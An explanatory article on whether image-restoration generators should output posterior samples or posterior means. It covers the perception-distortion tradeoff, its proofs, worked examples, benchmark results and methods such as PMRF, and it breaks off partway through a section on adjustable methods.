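# Should a Trustworthy Generator Output a Representative Sample or a Cautious Average?

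## What does it mean to output a sample or an average?

A generator is a program that produces data, such as an image or text, often from information that does not settle what the right output is. For example, a program that restores blurred pictures of handwritten digits might be given one that could be a 5 or a 6. It might return a crisp digit, say a 5, which looks like something a person wrote but may be the wrong digit. It might return a grey smear of both digits overlapping, which is fairly close to each but doesn't look like anything a person would write. Or it might state that the digit is a 5 or a 6 and give the odds of each, which is accurate but doesn't provide a picture.

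Much of the theory about this choice comes from image restoration and medical scanning, where the terms are easiest to pin down.

### Why the data leave several answers open

Restoring an image is an inverse problem, which means recovering an original from a measurement of it. The measurement process usually destroys information. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical cases: a mask removes pixels, a blur suppresses fine detail, and some instruments record the strength of a wave but lose its phase. Accelerated MRI records only some of the frequencies that make up the image, and software has to fill in the rest. For this reason, *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Daras, Chung and colleagues, 2024) groups it with repairing pictures that have holes in them.

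Different originals can then lead to the same measurement, and we cannot tell from the measurement alone which one produced it. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. In *Uncertainty Visualization via Low-Dimensional Posterior Projections*, Yair, Nehme and Michaeli (2023) kept only the bottom eight rows of pixels of a digit, and what remained fitted both a 7 and a 9. In another test, heavy noise left both an 8 and a 5 plausible.

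Noise alone can create the ambiguity. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) shrank images of digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained neural networks to enlarge them. No two images in the collection shrink to the same small picture, so without noise each small picture has one original, and the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly. But the closest small pictures are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. With added noise of size 0.3 or 0.6, one small picture could have come from several originals, and the networks began to return false details, with more at the higher noise level. A better network would not have removed the problem, because if two originals a distance *d* apart both fit the same noisy picture, any single output lies at least *d*/2 from one of them.

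### Prior, posterior, and what to take from it

Some candidates are more common than others, and a restorer can use that. The *prior* is the probability of each possible original before any measurement. For example, 5s and 6s are about equally common, and a 5 with two tails is rare. The *posterior* is the probability of each possible original given the measurement. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each candidate's prior probability by the probability that it would have produced this measurement, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

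The *posterior mean*, the "cautious average" of the title, is the probability-weighted average of all the possibilities. The *mode* is the most probable possibility. A *posterior sample* is one possibility that the program draws at random according to its posterior probability. If the posterior gives the 5 a probability of 60%, a program that samples returns a 5 in 60% of its runs and a 6 in the others. A crisp digit may therefore be a mode or a sample, and you can't tell which by looking at it. Daras and colleagues list the mode, the mean and the posterior sample as different kinds of recovery, and argue that anyone working on an ill-posed problem should define carefully which kind they want.

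If the program returns a value *c*, the expected squared error is the variance of the posterior plus the squared distance between *c* and the posterior mean. The program cannot change the variance, and the distance is zero only when *c* is the mean, so returning the mean minimises expected squared error. Returning the mode maximises the probability of being exactly right. Returning a posterior sample does neither, and its advantage appears only across many outputs.

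### A signal with three values

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. A signal is +1, 0 or −1. Suppose these values have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An instrument adds random noise from a bell curve with variance 1, and the reading is 0.5.

Under this noise, the probability of a reading falls off as exp(−*r*²/2), where *r* is the gap between the reading and the true value. The gap is 0.5 for both +1 and 0, and 1.5 for −1. Multiplying by the prior gives these weights:

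- for +1, 0.4 × 0.882 = 0.353
- for 0, 0.2 × 0.882 = 0.176
- for −1, 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.130

They add up to 0.659, and dividing each by that total gives a posterior of about 0.54 for +1, 0.27 for 0 and 0.20 for −1 (these sum to slightly more than one because of rounding). The reading lies exactly halfway between 0 and +1, so +1 is twice as probable as 0 only because it was twice as common to begin with.

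The mode is +1. The mean is 0.54 − 0.20, or about 0.34, which the signal never takes. A posterior sample is +1, 0 or −1, with the probabilities just given.

Suppose the instrument takes thousands of readings, each of a fresh signal. The posterior mode is +1 whenever the reading is positive and −1 whenever it is negative. It is never 0, although the signal is 0 a fifth of the time. Even a reading of exactly 0, which favours 0 the most, gives it a posterior probability of only 0.29, against 0.35 for each of the other values. The posterior means spread over the whole range between −1 and +1 and almost never equal a value the signal can take. Posterior samples are +1 in 40% of cases, −1 in 40% and 0 in 20%, the same proportions as the signal, because averaging the posterior over all readings gives the prior.

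The same thing happens with pictures. Blau and Michaeli built large images out of small ones drawn from a pool of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 identical blank squares, then added noise. The posterior means were blurry. The modes became increasingly blank as the noise rose, although ten squares in eleven held a digit. This happened because each digit image had a prior probability of 1 in 59,400, while the blank square had a prior probability of 1 in 11. With enough noise, the blank square is more probable than any individual digit image, even though "some digit" is far more probable than "blank".

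In other cases the mean and the mode coincide and both are atypical. Friedman and Weiss (2021), in *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors*, took a bell-curve prior over pictures of coloured shoes, converted one shoe to greyscale and added noise. The best estimate, whether mean or mode, was a grey shoe, the average over all possible colourings. Each posterior sample was a shoe in a definite colour.

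Paul Fieguth had made the general point in 2003, in a paper on sampling images. Friedman and Weiss quote his remark that these two types of estimate "do not represent a typical or representative sample of the system being studied". He wrote that people often want a random draw from the posterior instead, which he considered a much subtler and harder problem than estimation. For the mean, his remark plainly applies to a single output, since 0.34 is not a value of the signal. For the mode, it sometimes applies only to the collection of outputs. A single +1 is not unusual, but it is odd that a thousand modes contain no zeros.

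### Terms for judging an output

*Distortion* is how far the output is, on average, from the true original. Squared error is the usual measure, but there are many others, and they can rank the same outputs differently. For the reading of 0.5, the mean has the lowest expected squared error, but it is the worst of the three outputs when the measure is how often the output is exactly right, because the mean never matches the original exactly.

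*Perceptual quality*, or realism, is how closely the distribution of a system's outputs matches that of real examples. The *perception index* is a distance between those two distributions, and zero means perfect realism. One version, the "total variation" distance, measures how well an ideal observer can tell outputs from real examples. The observer sees one or the other, with equal chances, and must say which it is. Blau and Michaeli point out that the observer's best success rate is one half plus half of this distance, so at zero distance the observer can only guess. The table applies this to the three-valued signal.

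| Output | At a reading of 0.5 | Expected squared error there | Chance of being exactly right there | Over many readings | Ideal observer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0 | anything between −1 and +1 | 100% |
| Mode | +1 | 1.06 | 0.54 | +1 or −1, half each | 60% |
| Posterior sample | +1, 0 or −1 | 1.24 | 0.40 | +1, 0 and −1 as often as the signal | 50% |

The output with the smallest squared error is the easiest to recognise as artificial. Blau and Michaeli prove that this kind of conflict between low error and realism is general.

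Realism in this sense is a property of the system, not of any one picture. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, warn against confusing the two. A system may produce only natural-looking images and still leave out part of what exists, as the mode leaves out the zeros. Realism also doesn't require the output to be correct for the case at hand. A program that ignored the reading and returned +1, 0 or −1 at random, in the proportions of the prior, would have a perception index of zero.

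An output is *consistent* if it agrees with the measured data. We can check this by degrading the output in the same way as the original and seeing whether the result matches the measurement, exactly or to within the noise. As Ohayon and colleagues note, when the degradation involves no randomness, only a consistent output could be the original. But a consistent output can still be wrong. If the top of a digit is missing, a 7 and a 9 that both match the visible bottom rows are consistent. Their blurry average is consistent too, because averaging leaves those shared rows unchanged.

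*Hallucination* is plausible but false detail in an output, though definitions vary. Jin and colleagues also count visibly implausible artefacts, as a separate type, but exclude blur and missing texture, which are errors but add nothing that looks like content. By this definition, a smear of a 5 and a 6 is inaccurate but not a hallucination. A crisp 5 is a hallucination whenever the original was a 6, even if the program sampled it with exactly the right probability.

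A case from Iagaru and colleagues shows why consistency offers limited protection. One of their networks turned a small picture of a 4 into a clear 9. The 9 was consistent with the small picture, and the average result over about fifty variations of the noise was still a 9. The training images included no 4s, which may have contributed. But the network they trained without noise had also seen no 4s and still restored them accurately, so the missing 4s cannot be the whole explanation.

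*Calibration* is the agreement between stated or implied probabilities and how often things turn out true. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on language models, describes uncertainty as the probability that an answer is wrong. If a system attaches an uncertainty of 30% to many answers, about 30% of them should be wrong. Calibration is the main test for the remaining kind of output, the description of what is unknown. Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024) give an example of such a description in *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees*. When the top 70% of a digit is hidden, their network shows the blurred mean and, beneath it, the 7 and the 9 that the mean blends, each with a probability.

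Those probabilities are only as accurate as the prior. Suppose that in the three-valued example the true value was 0 half of the time, and +1 and −1 a quarter of the time each. At a reading of 0.5, the correct probability that the value is 0 would then be 0.59, but a system that still used the old prior would give 0.27. Returning many samples instead of a probability does not avoid the problem, because their spread also implies probabilities. Iagaru and colleagues caution that when a generator does not match the true distribution of images, such estimates may be miscalibrated and assign high confidence to a false detail.

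The same choice arises when a language model answers a factual question, because the model would give a range of answers over many tries. *SelfReflect* (2025) examines whether a written summary can convey that range. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) similarly contrasts a single generated answer, which shows one possibility, with an average over many answers, which represents their consensus.

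## Why can no output be both the most accurate and the most realistic?

For the three-valued signal, the output with the lowest squared error was also the easiest to recognise as artificial. Blau and Michaeli proved more generally that when the data leave the original uncertain, no measure of error can guarantee that the most accurate program is also realistic. When that program is not realistic, making it more realistic reduces its accuracy.

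### The real-or-fake test

Their definition of realism uses the ideal observer from the previous section, who must tell real images from outputs when both are equally likely. The observer knows how often each image *x* occurs among real photographs, *p*(*x*), and among outputs, *q*(*x*), but sees neither the original nor the measurement.

The best strategy is to answer "real" when *p*(*x*) is larger and "output" when *q*(*x*) is larger. Its success rate is half the sum, over all images, of the larger of the two probabilities. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference, and *p* and *q* each add up to one, so this sum is 1 + ½ Σ|*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|. The second term is the total variation distance, which explains the success rate given earlier:

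best success rate = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

The distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images, as Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024) note in *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*. If a tenth of real photographs contain readable text and no outputs do, the distance is at least 0.1, and an observer who looks only for text is right at least 55% of the time.

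If a program returned the same genuine photograph for every input, its output would look perfect in any one run, but its distance from the real distribution would be almost 1 because the distance compares proportions.

A single image's probability is not a reliable measure of its realism, as Theis (2024) shows in *What makes an image realistic?*. If a program simulates coin tosses in which heads is very slightly more likely than tails, the most probable long sequence is all heads, which anyone would take for a bug. Requiring a *typical* probability, neither too high nor too low, does not solve the problem. With a fair coin, every sequence of a given length has the same probability, so all heads still passes. Theis proposes a measure based on the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the image, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. He reports that there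 is still no widely accepted formal notion of realism for a single image.

### The best realism available at each level of error

Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic a program can be if its average error must stay below some limit *D*. The answer is the *perception-distortion function*:

*P*(*D*) = the minimum of *d*(*p*, *q*) over all programs with average distortion at most *D*

Here *d* is the perception index, which can be total variation or almost any other distance between distributions. The minimum is over every possible program that takes only the measurement as input, including programs that use random numbers, so no future algorithm can do better than the curve.

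The first part of their Theorem 3 is that *P*(*D*) never rises as *D* grows. If we relax the limit on error, every program that met the old limit still meets the new one, so the best available realism can't get worse.

The second part is that the curve is convex, which means that it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points. To see why, take the most realistic program with an average error of 10 and the most realistic one with an average error of 20. For each measurement, toss a fair coin to decide which program to run. The combination has an average error of 15, and its outputs are an even mixture of the two sets. For total variation and many other distances, a mixture is at most as far from the real distribution as the average of the two separate distances. So at an error of 15 there is a program at least as realistic as the halfway point on the line. (The first part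 of the theorem holds for any distance, while this part needs a distance with that mixing property.)

Convexity makes the trade lopsided at both ends. Blau and Michaeli work out a case in which the signal follows a bell curve with variance 1 and the program multiplies a noisy reading by a fixed number. They measure realism with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard comparison of distributions. When the noise also has variance 1, their formula gives these values:

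| Allowed squared error | Smallest distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|
| 0.500 (the minimum) | 0.153 |
| 0.510 | 0.053 |
| 0.550 | 0.005 |
| 0.586 | 0 |

Accepting 2% more error than the minimum removes about two thirds of the distance. At the other end of the table, reducing the distance from 0.005 to zero barely improves realism but raises the error by more than 6%. Noisier data make the conflict worse. With a noise variance of 4, the distance at the minimum error is 1.20, about eight times as large.

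A curve that is zero everywhere never rises and is convex, so Theorem 3 doesn't prove that there is a conflict. But suppose the most accurate program is unrealistic, so that the curve starts above zero. The curve must still reach zero, because some program always has zero distance, for example one that returns posterior samples. A convex curve that starts above zero and later reaches it has to fall the whole way, so every gain in realism along it means losing some accuracy. The remaining question is whether the most accurate program can be realistic.

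### Why a better measure of error does not remove the conflict

When accuracy is measured by squared error, the most accurate output is the posterior mean. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) uses the law of total variance, by which the variance of the originals equals the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance. If the data leave any uncertainty, the last term is positive, so the posterior means vary less than the originals and the two distributions can't match. In pictures, the missing variance shows up as low contrast and too much smoothness.

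Many researchers blamed the distortion measure and kept looking for one that agrees better with human judgement. Blau and Michaeli's first two theorems address whether any distortion measure guarantees realistic outputs when minimised.

An output can be both the most accurate and the most realistic on a single task. Suppose a signal is +1 or −1 equally often, an instrument adds noise with variance 1, and accuracy is measured by how often the output is wrong. The best output is the mode, which is +1 for positive readings and −1 for negative ones. Each comes up half the time, as in the real signal. But if 90% of the signals are +1, the mode is +1 in about 94% of cases, so the outputs no longer match the real frequencies. They matched in the first task only because it was symmetrical.

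Theorem 1 makes this general. If the measurement leaves the original uncertain, and a single program has the lowest average error, then arbitrarily small changes to the task can break the match between outputs and originals. The proof runs as follows:

1. The best output for a given measurement depends only on the posterior for that measurement. How often the measurement occurs makes no difference.
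2. Now let some measurements become more common, without changing any posterior. The best program stays the same, but the mix of originals shifts, and so does the mix of outputs.
3. The two mixes can stay equal under every such shift only if the program's outputs follow the posterior for each measurement. The best program would therefore have to be a posterior sampler.
4. A posterior sampler returns different outputs for the same measurement. It can have the lowest average error only if all those outputs tie for the lowest expected error.
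5. In that case, a program that always returned the same one of them would do equally well. The sampler would not be the only best program, which contradicts the assumption.

Theorem 2 covers ties. These arise with some modern measures that compare images by the features a neural network computes from them, because the network may compute the same features for different images. When several programs tie for the lowest error, we can construct two that return the tied outputs in different proportions, so at most one can match the real distribution. In the extreme case of a measure that assigns zero error to everything, a posterior sampler and a program that always returns a blank page both minimise the error.

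The two theorems allow exceptions. On a particular task, or under a measure with many ties, one output may be both the most accurate and fully realistic. But a developer who trains a program to minimise some measure of error, and wants to use the same measure for different noise levels or kinds of damage, can't count on realistic results.

### The first experiments

Blau and Michaeli tested the theory on their noisy digits with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real, which pushes the distribution of outputs towards that of real images.

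For restoration, they trained the generator to minimise a sum:

squared error + λ × the discriminator's penalty

The penalty is proportional to a distance between the two distributions, so each value of λ gives realism a different weight. They trained denoisers with values of λ from 0 to 0.3, on digits with noise of standard deviation 3. They measured realism with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match the real one.

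As λ rose, the denoisers' outputs went gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. The mode was a poor compromise between accuracy and realism, because one of these denoisers had the same squared error and was far more realistic. That denoiser was also nearly as realistic as digits picked at random without using the noisy image, and it had much less error than they did.

The experiment can't show that the curve is the true limit, since a better network might have done better. Blau and Michaeli had a firm check only at the accurate end of the curve, where they could compute the posterior mean exactly because the set of possible digits is finite. The GAN trained for accuracy came very close to that mean.

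They also compared 16 published methods of *super-resolution*, which enlarges a small image and fills in the missing detail. Each method magnified photographs from BSD100, a standard collection, fourfold. They scored realism with NIQE, a formula that measures how far an image departs from the usual statistics of natural photographs and doesn't need the original. They scored distortion in six ways: root-mean-square error, which compares pixels; SSIM, MS-SSIM, IFC and VIF, which are formulas meant to match human judgement better; and a comparison of features from a neural network.

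No method achieved both low distortion and high realism on any of the six distortion measures. Among the methods that came closest, the more accurate ones were less realistic. This conflict tended to be milder, though still present, for the measures that capture similarity of content. The pattern was the same with three other realism scores, and in colour as well as in brightness alone.

An empty corner is weaker evidence than a proof, because it shows only that none of these methods had reached it. Until 2016, every method was in the accurate but unrealistic part of the plot, and the realistic part was also empty until GANs and related techniques reached it. NIQE is also only a proxy for a distance between distributions. Blau and Michaeli left one of the 16 methods off the NIQE plots because its score was so bad, probably due to a crosshatch pattern in its outputs, although the method fared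 differently on other realism scores.

They advised reporting a realism score alongside distortion instead of ranking methods by distortion alone. A 2018 contest with 21 teams did this. *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution* (Blau, Mechrez and colleagues, 2018) reports that human raters confirmed that the entries improved on earlier methods.

### Do diffusion models show the same pattern?

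Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, have since become a common choice for realistic restoration, and they broadly show the same pattern. *Degradation-Aware and Structure-Preserving Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a method that has more error than competitors such as Real-ESRGAN but scores better on realism, and attributes the difference to the tradeoff. *Unleashing the Power of One-Step Diffusion based Image Super-Resolution* (2024) reports that GAN methods are generally more accurate than diffusion methods but produce worse-looking images.

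The type of model may matter less than these comparisons suggest. In *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024) observed that published diffusion models tend to be larger and trained for longer than competing GANs. When they matched the two for architecture, size, data and computing budget, the GAN did as well or better.

NTIRE, a set of annual contests in image restoration, gives a larger sample. Teams enlarge 100 test photographs fourfold. One ranking uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses squared error in decibels, so that 3 decibels more means about half the error. The other uses a "perceptual score" that adds up six measures of image quality. These are some of the results given by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)*, and by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in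 *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026*:

| Year and team | PSNR in decibels (rank) | Perceptual score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, SamsungAICamera | 33.46 (1st of 24) | 3.77 (3rd) |
| 2025, SNUCV | 22.53 (24th) | 4.35 (1st) |
| 2026, SamsungAICamera | 33.73 (1st of 31) | 4.79 (1st) |
| 2026, VEPG | 25.61 (25th) | 4.77 (2nd) |
| 2026, HONORAICamera | 25.70 (24th) | 4.48 (3rd) |
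| 2026, SFVision | 28.33 (22nd) | 2.84 (30th) |

In 2025, the team with the best perceptual score had the worst PSNR. In 2026, the teams ranked second to ninth for perceptual score were the eight with the lowest PSNR. The two highest-placed of these, VEPG and HONORAICamera, both used diffusion models.

However, the gap is much larger than the theory requires. SNUCV's result is almost 11 decibels below the best one, so its squared error is about twelve times as large. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Since one team reached 33.46 decibels, full realism must be possible at around 30.5. Most of the "perceptual" teams' error therefore has other causes. One may be mismatched training data, since HONORAICamera trained on images with blur, noise and compression damage, while the contest images had only been shrunk.

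SamsungAICamera's double win in 2026 doesn't contradict the theorem. Nobody knows the lowest possible error for these photographs, so the winning system may still be well short of the limit. The perceptual score also differs from realism as the theorem defines it. Two of its six parts, LPIPS and DISTS, compare the output with the original, so they measure distortion in Blau and Michaeli's sense. The other four score each image separately.

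Teams can also train on the score. SamsungAICamera used all six measures as training targets, and HONORAICamera added a target to raise one of them. The HONORAICamera team says this target can create false textures and that pictures look more natural without it, so training on it could raise the score while making the pictures less realistic. Theis warns more generally that the weaknesses of a realism measure often become apparent only when someone starts to optimise it.

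Zilberstein and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they varied the balance between accuracy and realism within one trained network. Their network learns to turn noise into an image along a gradual path and can jump ahead by any distance. With no jump, it returns an estimate of the posterior mean. With a jump to the end of the path, its outputs should follow the distribution of real images. The length of the jump therefore sets the balance. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features computed by a recognition network. Because FID compares sets, it is closer to the theorem's definition of realism than a score for single images.

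On noisy pictures of faces, turning the dial produced a smooth curve at each noise level, with realism improving as error grew. The curves were convex at three of the four noise levels and nearly straight at the highest. Zilberstein and colleagues attribute the straightness to imperfect training. The dial made little difference at low noise, because the posterior mean was already close to a real image, and its effect grew as the noise increased. On animal pictures with 90% of the pixels missing, the FID improved from 13.5 to 9.1 across the dial's range, while the PSNR fell from 25.0 to 23.2 decibels.

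However, the curve did not move steadily in one direction when a whole block of the picture was missing or when the instrument had lost the phase of a wave. These two cases don't contradict the theorem, because it describes the best possible programs, and this network is guaranteed to be best only for simple bell-curve signals.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not apply when the data determine the original, because a perfect copy has no error and is also perfectly realistic. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), which extends the theory to translation, states that the theorem applies only if some uncertainty about the right output remains once the input is known. The shrunken digits without noise, which a network restored almost perfectly, come close to the case where the theorem does not apply.

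It also gives no general figure for the size of the conflict. Freirich and colleagues show that when a signal has finitely many possible values, the curve consists of straight segments for any distortion measure. Even then, they have an explicit formula only for signals with two values. For more complicated signals, someone has to compute the curve for each task, and nobody knows the true distribution of photographs well enough to compute it exactly.

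The limit also depends on how realism is defined. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reviews the theory for compressed files, where file size is a third constraint. Under one definition, each part of the output only needs to have the right distribution by itself. Under stricter definitions, the whole sequence must have the right distribution, or the outputs for each compressed file must have it separately, and the minimum error is at least as high. If a video program has to make all the frames so far realistic as a sequence, motion is more consistent, but a mistake in one frame carries over into later ones. If it only has to make each frame realistic by itself, it has more freedom to correct the mistake. Blau and Michaeli's definition is loose because it doesn't require an output to fit its measurement.

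Blau and Michaeli point out that a program's accuracy and realism can improve together when it is far from the curve, and that they conflict only close to it. SamsungAICamera gained 0.27 decibels and a full point of perceptual score between 2025 and 2026, and SFVision ranked near the bottom for perceptual score without being especially accurate. A developer who says that a blurry or invented result was unavoidable therefore needs evidence that the program is near the curve.

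Finally, the theorem concerns what an ideal observer could detect, not what people see or believe. This observer knows both distributions exactly and can use differences too small for any person to notice. If a program altered one pixel in every output in a way that never occurs in real photographs, the observer would always be right, though the pictures would look flawless to everyone else. The observer also judges only whether an image came from a camera or a program. A doctor looking at a restored scan already knows a program produced it and wants to know whether the spot on the scan is in the patient.

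## How much accuracy does realism cost, and must the output be random?

Perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum squared error, and posterior sampling has exactly twice the minimum. Other outputs can be just as realistic and are usually more accurate. They often don't need to be random either, but they match the measured data less closely.

### Why a sample has twice the minimum error

Take a single measurement. As far as we can tell from the data, the original is a random draw from the posterior. Let *m* be the posterior mean and *V* the posterior variance. A program that samples makes a second draw from the same posterior. The two draws are independent, because the program has only the measurement to go on. The gap between them is

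sample − original = (sample − *m*) − (original − *m*)

The average square of each bracket is *V*. Squaring the difference also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the draws are independent and both have mean *m*. The expected squared error is therefore 2*V*. If the program returns *m* instead, the first bracket is zero and the expected squared error is *V*.

This is why, for the three-valued signal at a reading of 0.5, the sample had an error of 1.24 and the mean 0.62. The sample's error is twice the mean's for every measurement, and therefore also on average, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. Since posterior samples are perfectly realistic, perfect realism requires at most twice the mean's error. The proof assumes that the program samples the true posterior. A program that samples from a different distribution can have more error than this, or less if its samples vary too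 little.

### What averaging several samples achieves

The average of *k* independent samples still has mean *m*, but its variance is only *V*/*k*. Adding the variance of the original gives

expected squared error = (1 + 1/*k*) × *V*

as Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022) prove in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*. One sample has 100% more error than the minimum, an average of two has 50% more, an average of ten has 10% more, and an average of 64 has less than 2% more. *High Perceptual Quality Image Denoising with a Posterior Sampling CGAN* (2021) describes a network that serves as two denoisers for this reason. A single output looks realistic, and the average of 64 outputs comes close to the posterior mean.

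The formula also provides a test of whether a program samples the posterior. If it does, averaging two samples should raise the PSNR by 1.2 decibels, averaging eight by 2.5 and averaging 32 by 2.9. A program that ignores its random numbers would gain nothing. *A Conditional Normalizing Flow for Accelerated Multi-Coil MR Imaging* (2023) applies the test to MRI scans of brains and knees, and its model's gains match the theory almost perfectly. However, the test depends only on the samples' average and overall spread, so a program that added grainy noise of the right strength to the posterior mean would also pass.

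Comparing methods by single samples can be misleading. *BEACON* (2026), a method for restoring microscope images, had a lower PSNR than its two rivals when each returned one sample, but a higher PSNR when each averaged five or more. Its samples may have varied more around a more accurate average. Averaging more samples brought less benefit after 20 to 30, where the error is within 3% to 5% of the minimum according to the formula.

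### The lowest error at each level of realism

Averaging trades realism for accuracy, but other methods do this better. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) gives the lowest possible error at every level of realism.

They measure realism with the *Wasserstein-2 distance*. Given two equally large collections of images, we can pair each image in the first with one in the second and average the squared distances within the pairs. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average any pairing gives. When the collections contain single numbers instead of images, the best pairing matches them by rank, the smallest with the smallest and so on.

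Let *D*∗ be the minimum error, which the posterior mean achieves. Let *P*∗ be the Wasserstein-2 distance between the posterior means and real images. The lowest error for a system whose distance from real images is at most *P* is then

*D*(*P*) = *D*∗ + max(*P*∗ − *P*, 0)²

This holds for any kind of signal and any kind of measurement, as long as the variances are finite. The argument has four steps:

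1. For any program, the average squared error is *D*∗ plus the average squared distance between its outputs and the posterior means.
2. That extra term pairs each output with the posterior mean for the same measurement. This is only one of the possible pairings, so the extra term is at least the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance between the outputs and the posterior means.
3. The posterior means are at a distance of *P*∗ from real images, and the outputs are at a distance of at most *P*. The outputs must therefore be at least *P*∗ − *P* away from the posterior means, just as a town 10 miles from you is at least 7 miles from anyone within 3 miles of you. The extra error is at least (*P*∗ − *P*)².
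4. A blend achieves this minimum. Take the perfectly realistic output that is closest, on average, to the posterior mean. Mix the two pixel by pixel, giving the posterior mean a weight of *P*/*P*∗. The result is at a distance of *P* from real images and *P*∗ − *P* from the posterior means.

Averaging the two extreme outputs in different proportions therefore produces every best compromise, without training another model. The extra error grows with the square of the distance removed, so an even blend removes half of the distance and adds only a quarter of the extra error that perfect realism would require.

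For perfect realism, *P* is zero and the lowest error is *D*∗ + *P*∗². If we pair each original with the posterior mean for its own measurement, the average squared distance is *D*∗. The best pairing is at least as good, so *P*∗² is at most *D*∗, and the total is at most twice *D*∗. Posterior sampling is the most accurate perfectly realistic method only if no other pairing is better. This holds, for example, when the data determine one part of the signal exactly and reveal nothing about the rest. Freirich and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold in most practical situations, so posterior sampling usually has more error than perfect realism requires.

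### The numbers for a bell curve

The bell-curve signal from the previous section has variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, so the reading has variance 2. The posterior mean is half the reading, and the minimum error is 0.5. The posterior mean has a variance of only 0.5, so these outputs stay too close to zero to pass for real signals.

Dividing the reading by √2 instead gives outputs that have a variance of 1 and follow the same bell curve as the signal. The expected squared error is the variance of the signal plus the variance of the output, minus twice their covariance, which is 1 + 1 − 2/√2, or about 0.586.

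For two bell curves with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so *P*∗ is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. By the formula, the lowest error a perfectly realistic output can have is *D*∗ + *P*∗² = 0.5 + 0.086 = 0.586.

| Output | At a reading of 1 | Average squared error | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (reading ÷ 2) | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
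| Even blend of reading ÷ 2 and reading ÷ √2 | 0.60 | 0.521 | 0.146 |
| Average of ten posterior samples | 0.50, give or take 0.22 | 0.550 | 0.258 |
| Reading ÷ √2 | 0.71 | 0.586 | 0 |
| Posterior sample | 0.50, give or take 0.71 | 1.000 | 0 |

The average of ten samples is nearly as unrealistic as the posterior mean, and the even blend is both more realistic and more accurate than that average. A single posterior sample is exactly as realistic as the reading divided by √2 but has 71% more error.

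The error that perfect realism must add depends on how much uncertainty the data leave. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) give the general formula for this case in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*. The most accurate perfectly realistic output is the reading divided by √(1 + noise variance). Its error is 2% above the minimum when the noise variance is 0.1, 17% above when it is 1, 38% above when it is 4 and 82% above when it is 100. The error of posterior sampling is 100% above the minimum at every noise variance.

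### How restoration systems use the result

Freirich and colleagues tried blending on BSD100 photographs magnified fourfold. They used EDSR, a network trained for low error, as the accurate extreme and ESRGAN, a GAN, as the realistic one. The blends came closer to the estimated limit than the existing methods they evaluated. One blend had a root-mean-square error of 18.15, almost the same as the 18.09 of another GAN, SRGAN, and scored better on realism. However, the realism score used only the averages and covariances of small patches, which leave out much of what makes a picture look real.

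ESRGAN is also only a rough substitute for the realistic extreme that the theory calls for. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (PMRF) approximates that extreme directly. Its developers first train a network to minimise squared error, so that it returns roughly the posterior mean, which is a blurry picture. They then train a second network to predict the direction to the original from points along the straight line between each blurry picture and its original. To restore a new picture, PMRF computes the blurry version and follows the predicted directions in small steps, 25 in the main tests.

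Ohayon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the result is perfectly realistic and has no more error than a posterior sample. In the bell-curve case, the result is exactly the reading divided by √2. In practice, they add a little noise to the blurry picture before the second stage, because the networks otherwise have trouble turning smooth pictures into detailed ones. The added noise can increase the error slightly.

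On 3,000 pictures of faces damaged by blur, shrinking, noise and compression, PMRF had both the best FID (37.46) and the best PSNR (26.37 decibels) of 11 methods. The method with the second-best FID (38.43) had a PSNR of only 24.80. These methods differ in many ways, so better evidence for the theory comes from a second experiment, in which PMRF and posterior samplers were trained with the same architecture and settings. In most tasks, PMRF had clearly less error than the samplers and was no less realistic.

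Two methods from 2026 let the user choose a point between the extremes. The first is the flow map denoiser of Zilberstein and colleagues, whose adjustable jump the previous section described. They prove that if the signal follows a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, changing the length of the jump traces *D*(*P*) exactly, from the posterior mean to the best perfectly realistic output. If the variances differ, only the two ends are exact. Training takes about ten days on eight processors, compared with four days for an ordinary flow model.

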